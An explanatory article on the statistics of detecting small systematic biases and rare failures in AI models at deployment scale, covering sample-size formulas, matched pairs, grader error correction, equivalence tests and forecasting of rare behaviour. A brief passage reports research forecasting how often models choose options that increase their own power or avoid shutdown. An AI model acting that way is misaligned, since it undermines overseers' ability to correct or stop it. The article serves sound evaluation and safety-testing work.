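# Detecting small systematic biases in AI models whose harm appears only at deployment scale

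## What a small systematic bias is and how scale changes its effect

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of writing and produces text in reply to what a user types. Companies use these models to answer questions, write software, summarize documents and sort applications. A systematic bias in a model is a consistent shift of its behavior in one direction. The shift can be too small for any user to notice or for an ordinary test to catch before release. It can still change many outcomes, because a single model may now do work that thousands of separate people used to do.

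A model that screens job applications for many employers might pass 50.0% of applications from one group on to an interview, but 49.5% of those from an equally qualified second group. If the employers together received 10 million applications a year, half from each group, 2,475,000 of the second group's applications would lead to an interview, compared with 2,500,000 at the first group's rate. The gap of 0.5 percentage points would cause 25,000 extra rejections a year.

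None of those 25,000 people could find out that the bias had changed their result. The model rejects about 2.5 million applicants from the second group that year, and about 99 in every 100 of them would have been rejected without the bias too. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, which looks like all the other rejections. An employer sees more decisions, but still too few to detect the bias. With 100 applicants from each group, the bias reduces the second group's interviews by half an interview on average, while chance alone routinely shifts the difference between the groups by about seven in either direction.

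*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), a study of influences that models leave out of their stated reasoning, defines a bias as a systematic shift in a decision caused by the presence or absence of some attribute. This is narrower than the everyday sense of "bias" as unfairness, because whether the shift is wrong depends on the task. One of the models tested favored job candidates with better Spanish, which an employer hiring for a Madrid call center might well want. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, also starts from systematic favoring as opposed to random error, but it moves straight on to stereotypes and inequity. The narrower sense suits a question about size better, because a tester can measure a shift before anyone has agreed whether it is wrong.

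### Systematic shift and random variation

Screening results vary even without bias. Different people apply each week, and a language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same application can pass on one run and fail on the next. Over many decisions, most of this random variation cancels out, but a systematic shift does not, because it always pushes results in the same direction.

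In the screening example, the effect of the bias grows faster than the chance variation as more people apply. If *n* people apply from each group, the bias produces 0.005 × *n* extra rejections. The difference in rejections between the groups also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(*n*/2) if the pass rate is near 50% and the decisions are independent. The difference falls within one standard deviation of its expected value about two times in three.

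| Applicants from each group | Extra rejections from the bias | Chance variation (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 707 |
| 5,000,000 | 25,000 | 1,581 |

A bias of half a percentage point stays the same size as the number of applicants grows, but it affects more people. A hundred times as many applicants means a hundred times as many extra rejections but only ten times as much chance variation. Below about 20,000 applicants per group, chance variation is typically larger than the effect of the bias. At 5 million, the effect is about sixteen times as large as the chance variation.

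The total effect of a bias of fixed size grows in proportion to use, so *AI Insights* overstates the case when it says that building language models into decision-making "increases these risks exponentially". Growth could be faster if biased outputs entered the training data of later models, a loop that the guidance describes but does not measure. Its comparison with human prejudice is easier to defend, because recruiters' biases differ in direction and degree, and some offset one another. When many employers use the same model, they all share its bias, so an applicant whom it puts at a disadvantage with one employer faces the same disadvantage at the next.

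The way people express a gap can make it look larger or smaller. A fall from 50.0% to 49.5% is a difference of 0.5 percentage points, but a relative fall of 1%, because 0.5 is 1% of 50. Which description matters more depends on the base rate, meaning how often the decision occurs without the bias. Suppose the employers were far choosier and the model passed only 2.0% of the first group and 1.5% of the second. The gap would still be 0.5 percentage points, and 5 million applicants would still lose 25,000 interviews, but the second group's chances would be a quarter lower than the first group's. A relative fall of 1% from a base rate of 2.0% would mean only 1,000 fewer interviews. A report that a model is "1% less likely" to pass someone is therefore of little use without the base rate.

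The gap of 0.5 percentage points is an average, and the model may apply it unevenly. If the whole effect fell on a tenth of the vacancies, the gap there would be 5 percentage points. The example also assumes that the two groups are equally qualified, but real groups of applicants rarely match exactly. Someone who found the same gap in an employer's records would first have to rule out differences between the groups in experience or in the jobs they sought.

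### A rare failure, a shifted decision and a slight slant

Harm that appears only at scale takes more than one form. The screening model is a case of a small shift in a common decision. It makes the decision millions of times, about half the answers are rejections with or without the bias, and no single rejection is recognizable as the product of bias. Only a comparison of the groups reveals it:

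5,000,000 applicants × 0.005 = 25,000 extra rejections a year.

A rare failure works differently. Here the model nearly always behaves properly, and once in a long while it does something plainly wrong, such as giving instructions for making a poison gas. A person who read that response would recognize the failure at once. The trouble is that so few responses contain it. ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the company OpenAI, gives an idea of the volumes involved. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, put its traffic at 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, in an opening passage that National Review quoted. If one response in 100,000 went wrong at that volume, the total would be:

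18,000,000,000 messages × 0.00001 = 180,000 failures a week.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) considers failures so serious that a single occurrence could be catastrophic. For these, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one occurrence rather than the total number. That chance also rises with use. A failure with odds of one in 100,000 per response has about a 1% chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 responses and a 63% chance in 100,000, and it is almost certain to occur in a million.

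The remaining case is a slight slant present in most answers. Imagine a model that describes one side of a tax proposal a shade more warmly than the other, almost whenever someone asks. Even a small collection of answers would contain the slant many times over. What a tester lacks is a yardstick fine enough to register it, and an agreed idea of what a neutral answer would be. The harm is also one step further away, because it depends on what readers do afterwards. Suppose 100 million people read such answers and one in a thousand comes to a different view as a result (both numbers are invented):

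100,000,000 readers × 0.001 = 100,000 changed opinions.

The multiplication is as simple as in the other two cases, but the 0.001 is much harder to estimate because doing so requires studying people as well as the model's output.

### The size of a test and the volume of use

Before releasing a model, a company examines its responses to a set of test prompts. Jones and colleagues estimate that such a set usually has hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. In July 2025, ChatGPT users sent close to 30,000 messages a second, enough to match a 1,000-query test set in about a thirtieth of a second. The running example's 10 million job applications, a full year's worth, equal less than six minutes of that traffic.

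Today's volume is almost certainly higher. The 2025 count came from 700 million weekly users, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion. If each person still sent about 26 messages a week, the weekly total would now be around 31 billion. This extrapolation may be too low, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. The 2025 study also covered only the consumer product, and screening of job applications would mostly run through business software. Friar (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The Work Now Within Reach*, says the company's products reach 2.5 million businesses.

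Suppose a tester runs a test of ordinary size, giving the screening model 1,000 applications from each group, and the model happens to pass 500 from the first and 495 from the second. The measured gap is exactly the true one, 0.5 percentage points. But a different sample would have given a different figure, so the tester reports a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. Here the interval runs from 4.9 points against the second group to 3.9 points in its favor, so the result is consistent with the real bias, no bias, or a bias several times as large in either direction. The same calculation on the full year's 10 million decisions gives a range of 0.44 to 0.56 points against the second group.

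A false positive is a report of a bias that does not exist, and a false negative is a failure to report one that does. Testers commonly accept a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of tests on an unbiased model would report a bias. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a bias of a given size if the bias is there. For a gap of 0.5 points and 1,000 applicants from each group, the power is just under 6%. The tester would report a bias barely more often than if the model had none, and about a quarter of those reports would name the wrong group as the disadvantaged one. If such a test finds no bias, that is almost no evidence that the model is free of small biases. A larger sample would help, but the number of cases needed rises steeply as the bias gets smaller.

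Published results are consistent with this. Arcuschin and colleagues had seven models decide whether to interview candidates, using 1,336 pairings of a résumé with a job description. They compared versions of the same input that differed in one attribute, which is a more sensitive test than comparing two separate groups of applicants. They report hiring biases of 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, roughly five to ten times the gap in the running example. Most favored women or candidates with names common among Black Americans. The results don't show whether smaller biases were absent from those models or present but undetected.

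In a far larger test, OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million past conversations from several versions of its GPT-5 model to study how to predict a model's behavior after release. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses should appear about 13 times in a sample of that size. Even so, ChatGPT handled about 1.3 million messages every 45 seconds in mid-2025.

Test prompts differ from real ones in kind as well as in number. The company's researchers write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that tests across the industry generally combine artificial prompts, hand-written ones, and real ones picked for being difficult, severe or hostile. Such prompts are good for finding out whether a model can fail under pressure, but they are a poor guide to prevalence, the share of real responses in which the behavior occurs, because ordinary users seldom write anything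 like them. Jones and colleagues point out that even if the test prompts came from exactly the same source as the real ones, a few thousand of them would still miss failures that appear over billions of prompts.

### Detecting a bias and judging it

Measurement can show whether a bias exists and how large it is, but whether to accept it is a question of values and policy. Statistical significance means that chance alone would seldom produce the result, which doesn't settle whether the bias is acceptable. With 5 million applicants in each group, a gap of 0.1 percentage points would easily be statistically significant, but an employer might still reasonably decide to fix other defects in its hiring first. A gap of 3 percentage points could be doing serious damage even if a small test failed to confirm it.

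*AI Insights* treats employment screening as high risk from the outset and tells organizations that use a model to set their own thresholds for acceptable bias, recording the reasons for them and who approved them. It does not give a number or explain how a threshold should account for volume, so the same 0.5-point bias could pass both at a firm with 200 applicants a year and at a service that handles 10 million. Test results cannot settle whether 25,000 small losses spread over 25,000 people add up to one large wrong, because that is a moral question.

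A threshold for acceptable bias is useful only if someone can measure which side of it a model falls on. A company might decide not to release any screening model with a gap between groups above 1 percentage point, and then test each model on 1,000 applicants from each group. The confidence interval for the gap would be almost 9 points wide. Whether the true gap was 0.5 points or 2, the interval would nearly always include values on both sides of the limit.

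## How many test cases it takes to see a small bias

Before running a test, a tester can work out how many cases it needs. The number depends on how small a gap the tester wants to find, how much the decisions vary by chance, and how often the tester will tolerate a wrong conclusion. For the screening model, the test needs about 157,000 applications from each group. A better design can reduce that number by a factor of ten, but some common shortcuts only make a test look more precise than it is.

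### The sample-size formula

Suppose the tester runs *n* applications from each group, and the model's true pass rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂. The measured gap varies from one test to the next around the true gap. The standard error, which is the typical size of that variation, is:

√([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*)

To keep false positives to the usual 5%, the tester reports a bias only when the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The usual target for power is 80%. In 80% of tests, the measured gap falls no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one, so the true gap has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives:

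*n* per group ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For pass rates of 50.0% and 49.5%, the part in square brackets is almost 0.5 and the squared gap is 0.000025, so the formula gives 157,000 test cases per group. Larger differences require far fewer. *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* used the same formula to plan a comparison between expected failure rates of 12.3% and 28.2%, which required 97 samples per group.

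The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the required sample size. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) makes this point for surgeons planning clinical trials.

| Rates compared | Gap in percentage points | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0% and 49.5% | 0.5 | 157,000 |
| 50.0% and 49.75% | 0.25 | 628,000 |
| 50.0% and 49.9% | 0.1 | 3.9 million |
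| 1.0% and 1.1% | 0.1 | 163,000 |

Finding a gap of 0.1 points in the screening model would take more than three-quarters of the 5 million applications each group sends in a year. The same gap is much easier to find at a base rate of 1%, because counts of uncommon events vary less, but a rise from 1.0% to 1.1% is a relative increase of 10%. A relative change of 1%, like the screening model's, would be 0.01 points at that base rate, and finding it would take nearly 16 million cases per group.

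For a fixed number of cases, the formula can also be solved for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest bias that the test would find with 80% power. With 1,000 applications from each group and pass rates near 50%, this is 6.3 percentage points.

A test this weak also exaggerates the gaps it detects. The measured gap has to exceed about 4.4 points to be statistically significant, so if the true gap is 0.5 points, any significant result would overstate it by a factor of almost nine or more. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) warned of this exaggeration and, after reviewing published experiments in language processing, concluded that underpowered experiments were common. For several tasks in GLUE, then a popular set of language tests, most attempted comparisons with the best existing models lacked adequate power. Those experiments were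 meant to detect improvements in quality, which are often much larger than half a point.

### What matched pairs save

Much of the chance variation comes from differences in how strong the applicants are. A tester can remove most of it by using matched pairs, which are two copies of one application that differ only in the attribute under test. However strong or weak the applicant, a pair affects the gap only if it is discordant, meaning the model passes one copy and rejects the other.

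The tester can score a pair +1 if the model passes only the first group's copy, −1 if it passes only the second group's, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap. For a small gap, the variance of the scores is almost exactly the share of pairs that are discordant, so the formula becomes:

pairs needed ≈ 7.85 × share of discordant pairs / gap²

If 5% of pairs are discordant, finding a gap of 0.5 percentage points takes about 15,700 pairs, or 31,400 decisions, compared with 314,000 decisions for two separate groups. Of the 785 or so discordant pairs, about 432 would favor the first group and 353 the second.

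Pairing saves fewer test cases as the share of discordant pairs, those whose two copies get different decisions, rises. At 20%, the test needs 62,800 pairs. If the model decided each copy as if by a separate coin toss, half the pairs would be discordant and the tester would need 157,000 pairs, as many as the applicants per group in the unpaired test. Discordance can be low where the decision rules are clear. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) gave eight models loan applications, grade appeals and emergency-room cases, each with either an emotional personal story or a neutral passage of similar length. The decision differed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs, or 2.9%. At that rate, about 9,000 independent pairs would reveal a gap of half a percentage point.

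The hiring results of Arcuschin and colleagues came from 1,336 cases. If 5% of the matched pairs were discordant, the minimum detectable effect was about 1.7 points, and larger once they allowed for testing many attributes. They would usually have missed a bias of half a point.

### Why more runs cannot replace more prompts

Running a model again is cheap, while writing a realistic new prompt takes work. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of model testing from the AI company Anthropic, shows how far repetition can help. Miller compares two models that answer the same questions, but the arithmetic is the same for one model and two copies of an application. The variance has one part that comes from the choice of questions, because the gap is larger on some than on others, and another that comes from the model's randomness between runs. Running every question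 *K* times reduces only the latter:

questions needed ≈ 7.85 × (question variance + run variance / *K*) / gap²

In Miller's worked example, the question variance is 1/9, the run variance is zero, and the gap is 3 percentage points, so the test needs 969 questions. Miller concluded that new tests should have at least 1,000. That is enough to separate models a few points apart, but detecting a gap of half a point would take almost 35,000 questions under the same assumptions.

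Another of Miller's examples has 198 questions and a run variance of 1/6 for each model. Going from one run per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to about 7.5. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6, because the 198 questions would still be a small sample of everything users might ask. Similarly, a tester who ran the same 1,000 applications a million times each would know almost exactly how the model treats those applicants, but would not know how the next thousand differ from them.

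When a model answers in a single word without reasoning first, the tester can learn as much from one run as from unlimited runs by reading the probability of each answer. The model computes these probabilities for every candidate token (a word or part of a word) before picking one. If the probability of "pass" is 52% for one copy of an application and 51% for the other, the tester can record the difference directly, although one ordinary run of each copy would reveal almost nothing. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculates that using the probabilities removes two-thirds of the variance, the most that repeated runs could remove. This method does not work when the model writes out its reasoning before deciding, because the final probability then depends on the reasoning in that particular run.

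Some testers instead lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Miller advises against this. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so pass probabilities of 52% and 51% both become certain passes and the difference disappears. Pass probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5%, also one point apart, become a certain pass and a certain rejection. Unless employers also run the model at zero, the test measures behavior their applicants will never encounter.

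#### Prompts that resemble one another

New prompts add less information when they come from the same source. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this on real data, the standard error was about three times as large as the simple formula gave. Offsetting that takes about nine times as many questions, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

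Statisticians call this loss the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of observations in a cluster, and *ρ*, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, provides figures for a worked case. The study tested whether a model's earlier verdicts in a conversation influence its next one, using 12 models and 63 test items, such as pieces of code to approve or reject. More than 84,000 responses yielded 8,387 measurements, or about 133 per item, with an intraclass correlation of 0.066:

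1 + 132 × 0.066 ≈ 9.7

Dividing 8,387 by 9.7 gives an effective sample of about 860, close to Temkit's rounded figure of 870. More measurements on the same 63 items would hardly have helped, because the effective sample could never exceed 63 / 0.066, or about 950.

For a claim about language models in general, the effective sample is even smaller than 860, because measurements from the same model also resemble one another. This intraclass correlation is weaker, at 0.026, but there are only 12 models, with about 700 measurements each, so the design effect is about 19 and the effective sample is about 440.

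A tester might try to reach 157,000 applications per group by making 157 variants of each of 1,000 résumés. If the intraclass correlation among variants of the same résumé were also 0.066, those applications would give about as much information as 13,900 independent ones.

#### When the usual error bars are too narrow

All these formulas use the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent measurements approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that relying on the theorem is reasonable for tests with thousands of questions, but that below a few hundred it usually gives error bars that are much too small. For example, if a model passes 19 of 20 cases, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from 85% to 105%, which includes impossible values and leaves out plausible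 low ones. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 76% to 99%.

Miller recommends the central limit theorem for tests with many questions, but an illustrative table in the guide also applies it to HumanEval, a coding test with only 164. Bowyer and colleagues warn against using the theorem on small tests, and they have the better case on that point. Their warning hardly affects a test with 157,000 applications per group unless someone breaks the results down by occupation or language, because some categories may then contain only a few dozen applications. The warning also applies to rare failures in larger tests. A behavior that appears in 1% of responses occurs only about ten times in 1,000, too few for the normal approximation to be reliable.

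### Errors made by the grader

Scoring a screening decision is easy, because the model either passes the applicant or does not. To find out whether an answer is politically slanted or gives dangerous advice, someone has to read it. Testers often use a grader, usually another language model, to label each response. The grader's mistakes limit how small a bias the test can detect, and labeling more responses does not remove that limit.

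Suppose one response in 1,000 shows some bad behavior, and the grader correctly labels 90% of the bad responses (its sensitivity) and 99% of the good ones (its specificity). Out of 100,000 responses, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 999 of the 99,900 good ones. The apparent prevalence is 1.09%, almost eleven times the true figure, and about 92% of the flags are false.

The tester can correct the total after measuring the grader's error rates. Call the true prevalence *θ*, the sensitivity *q*₁, the specificity *q*₀ and the flagged share *p*. Flags come either from bad responses that the grader catches or from good ones that it mislabels:

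*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*)

Collecting the terms in *θ* gives *p* = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)*θ* + (1 − *q*₀), and therefore:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.001, the true prevalence. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it to AI graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). In their simulations, 95% confidence intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time.

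For rare behavior, the correction is very sensitive to errors in the estimated error rates. If the tester believed the grader flagged 1.0% of good responses but the real figure was 1.1%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.21%, about twice the true value. If the real figure was 0.9%, the corrected prevalence would be slightly below zero.

To estimate the grader's error rates, people have to label a sample of responses that the grader has also labeled. Lee and colleagues give a variance formula for calculating how large this sample must be. To measure a prevalence of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to label about 200,000 good responses, even if the grader labeled an unlimited number of others. Without a grader, they could reach the same precision by labeling about 16,000 responses drawn at random. Lee and colleagues also find that, in general, a corrected grader beats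 human labels alone only when it is accurate enough and the behavior is neither very rare nor nearly universal. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of AI answers, met this condition, though one did on an easier set of comparisons.

For rare behavior, it is usually cheaper to have people check every flagged response. In the example, they would read 1,089 responses and discard the 999 false alarms. They would still need to estimate how many bad responses the grader missed, but an error in that estimate would change the result less. If the grader caught 80% of the bad responses and the tester assumed it caught 90%, the estimated rate of bad responses would be about a tenth too low.

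When the tester compares two groups or two models, the grader's errors partly cancel. If its error rates are the same on both sides, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, so a gap of 0.5 points would appear as about 0.45. But if the grader wrongly flags 1.0% of neutral answers about one political party and 1.5% of those about another, it creates a gap of about half a point where none exists. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that the grader behaves the same way on each. The correction is also unstable when the grader is weak, because it divides by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is then close to zero.

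Temkit found that when models graded several items in one conversation, their earlier verdicts moved them toward answering "no" by about 5 percentage points on average, ten times the gap in the screening example. Starting a new conversation for each item avoids this.

The number of human-labeled examples needed to detect a grader's bias can range from five to more than a thousand. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared models' marks for student essays with human marks, adding essays five at a time until the 95% confidence interval for the average difference excluded zero. Five essays were enough when models marked grammar about a full point too low on a five-point scale. For one model whose overall marks were only about 0.05 points too low on a six-point scale, it took 515 essays in one set and 1,460 in another. In 2 of 200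 combinations of model, skill, instructions and data, the interval still included zero after all the essays had been added. These counts are probably too low, because checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result makes a chance finding more likely.

### Showing that a bias is below a limit

Gan (2025) stresses in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* that a non-significant result alone cannot show whether there is no effect or the test was too small to detect one. Calculating the test's power afterwards from the measured gap doesn't help, since that only restates the original result.

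A tester who wants to show that any bias is small needs an equivalence test. Before the test, the tester chooses a margin, the largest bias that would count as negligible. The tester can claim that the bias is smaller than the margin only if the whole confidence interval lies within the margin on either side of zero. With a margin of 0.5 points, an interval from −0.2 to +0.3 points would support that claim. An interval from −4.9 to +3.9 points, like the one from 1,000 applications per group, would not, although both intervals include zero.

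Showing that any bias is within 0.5 points of zero can take more data than finding a bias. If the screening model had no bias, the tester would need about 210,000 applications per group for an 80% chance that the whole 95% confidence interval fell within that margin. Many equivalence tests use a 90% interval, which lowers the number to about 171,000. If the true bias were 0.25 points, half the margin, the tester would need about 628,000 applications per group with a 95% interval.

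Chun and Elkins used this approach to argue that emotional stories hardly affect models that apply fixed rules. They set a margin of 3 percentage points, citing tolerances in lending, emergency triage and grading. Across eight models, the stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4. The pooled result passes because this interval is inside the margin, but it is also compatible with a bias of half a point in either direction. For the 5 million applicants in the second group, a 3-point margin would allow up to 150,000 extra rejections a year.

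With 20 runs of a case under each condition, the paper's minimum detectable effect is 44 points, so we can learn little from any single case. For all 14,618 responses together, the text gives 2.2 points but a caption gives 1.6. The correct figure is 2.2, because the responses are split into two groups of about 7,300, and 1.6 would require 14,618 in each. The width of the published interval also implies 2.2. But the responses cover only nine basic scenarios, so the limit is much less informative about how the models would handle a new one.

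Some of the paper's other claims do not pass its own test. A harder version removed the rules against considering personal stories and mixed the stories in with the facts. Approvals rose by 2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. Chun and Elkins describe this as within the 3-point margin, but only the central estimate is. The interval extends well past the margin, so the result is inconclusive.

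In an extension to five immigration scenarios, the average shift was +0.8 points (interval +0.4 to +1.1), which is statistically significant but negligible by the chosen margin. Six of the eight models did not shift at all, but Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, approved 6.1 points more often after an emotional story. Its interval, from 3.2 to 8.7 points, lies entirely outside the margin.

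## Estimating behavior too rare to appear in a test

A larger test measures common decisions, such as passing or rejecting an applicant, more precisely, but a rare failure may not appear in the test at all. A tester can still calculate how common the failure might be, and newer methods try to estimate its rate without waiting for it to happen by chance.

### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a tester runs *n* prompts and finds no failures. If each response fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of a clean test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

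(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting complication-free series of more than 30 patients. The approximation is very good for larger samples. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) works through the exact formula, which requires 2,995 clean cases to put the limit below 1 in 1,000, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three.

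| Clean responses | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures the limit allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

A test of 3,000 prompts that finds no failures is still compatible with a million failures in a billion uses. ChatGPT handled about a billion uses every nine hours in mid-2025. The true failure rate may be far lower, or zero, but a model that fails once in 100,000 responses would pass such a test 97% of the time.

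The limit is too low if the prompts resemble one another or the grader misses failures. If the grader catches only 90% of failures, the limit after 3,000 prompts rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 900.

In drug safety, regulators expect companies to apply the rule to side effects that never occurred in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is. The limit depends only on the number of patients, so a small trial gives a high limit even for a harmless drug.

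### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues extract more information from a test with no failures by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to it shows the behavior. The same query can produce many different responses, so two queries that both received harmless answers in a test might have elicitation probabilities of one in 100 and one in a billion. A tester can estimate this probability by running the query many times. For one exact wording of the response, the tester can calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model gives to each token.

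The tester next ranks the queries by elicitation probability. In a test of 1,000 queries, about ten fall in the top 1% and about one in the top 0.1%. A deployment of 100,000 queries will include about one from the top 0.001%, which the test probably missed. The tester wants to know the elicitation probability at that 0.001% threshold.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods, offers a way to extrapolate. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three known distributions. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and assume that the highest scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution. If so, the score that only one query in *n* exceeds rises in a straight line with the logarithm of *n*:

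score ≈ *c* + *d* × ln *n*

They estimate *c* and *d* from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to the size of the deployment.

Every tenfold increase in queries divides −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose the elicitation probability *p* is 0.1% at the edge of the top 1% of queries and 1% at the edge of the top 0.1%. Then −ln *p* falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of 1.5. Two more tenfold increases bring it down to 2.05, or a probability of 13%. The forecast is that the riskiest of 100,000 queries would produce the behavior about 13% of the time, compared with about 1% for the riskiest query in the test.

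That 13% is the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among all the queries in a deployment. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure if the model answers every query once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can be very different. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Worst-query risk matters most when an attacker can find the most effective query and repeat it. Aggregate risk is the better guide to failures that have a small chance of occurring on each of many ordinary queries.

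To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 requests for dangerous technical information. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For aggregate risk, they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

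| Quantity forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 means a factor of about 50 and 2.4 a factor of about 250. The extreme-value forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that percentage and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while the baseline did so in 72%. The lower rate matters because an underestimate could lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

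Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses and checked them for a key term. The average error in worst-query risk was only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability would be the same in deployment as in the test gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. But these simulated deployments had at most 10,000 queries.

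The method also worked on queries from users with no harmful intent. The researchers had a model write roughly 100,000 sets of instructions that a business might give a model, such as how to act as a medical or sales assistant. They then forecast how likely a model following these instructions was to choose options that increased its own power or kept it from being shut down. The forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.06 powers of ten, half that of the baseline.

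The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the straight line to continue to much larger volumes, but forecasting a billion uses from 1,000 test queries means extrapolating a millionfold from ten data points. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead keeps the forecasting method fixed and trains AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, so that their worst cases become easier to forecast.

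### Importance sampling

A tester can also use importance sampling, which means deliberately making failures more common in the test and then correcting the estimate to account for this. Suppose one query in 10,000 mixes two languages, and a model fails on 10% of those queries and never on others. Its overall failure rate is one in 100,000, so an ordinary test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no failures.

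The tester instead makes half of the 1,000 queries mixed-language ones and sees about 50 failures. Mixed-language queries are 5,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure counts as only 1/5,000 of a failure:

50 × (1/5,000) / 1,000 = 0.00001

This recovers the true rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error of about 14% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million queries for the same precision. In general, the tester weights each failure *x* by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test, and averages over all *k* cases:

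estimated rate = (1/*k*) × sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the failures

The estimate is correct on average as long as the test could include every case that might fail, but a single test can still be badly wrong. Suppose the same model also fails on one in 50,000 single-language queries, which raises its true failure rate to three in 100,000. The 500 single-language queries would produce such a failure in only about 1% of tests. In the rest, the estimate would be around a third of the true rate. When such a failure did appear, it would count as two failures and push the estimate to almost 70 times the true rate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

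The tester in the example already knew where the failures were. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, show how to find failures when questions are made by filling names and numbers into a template. They start with random values, shift sampling toward values that produced errors, and repeat. On one school mathematics template, 82% of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. Because errors clustered, importance sampling needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling.

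#### Searching for inputs that trigger a failure

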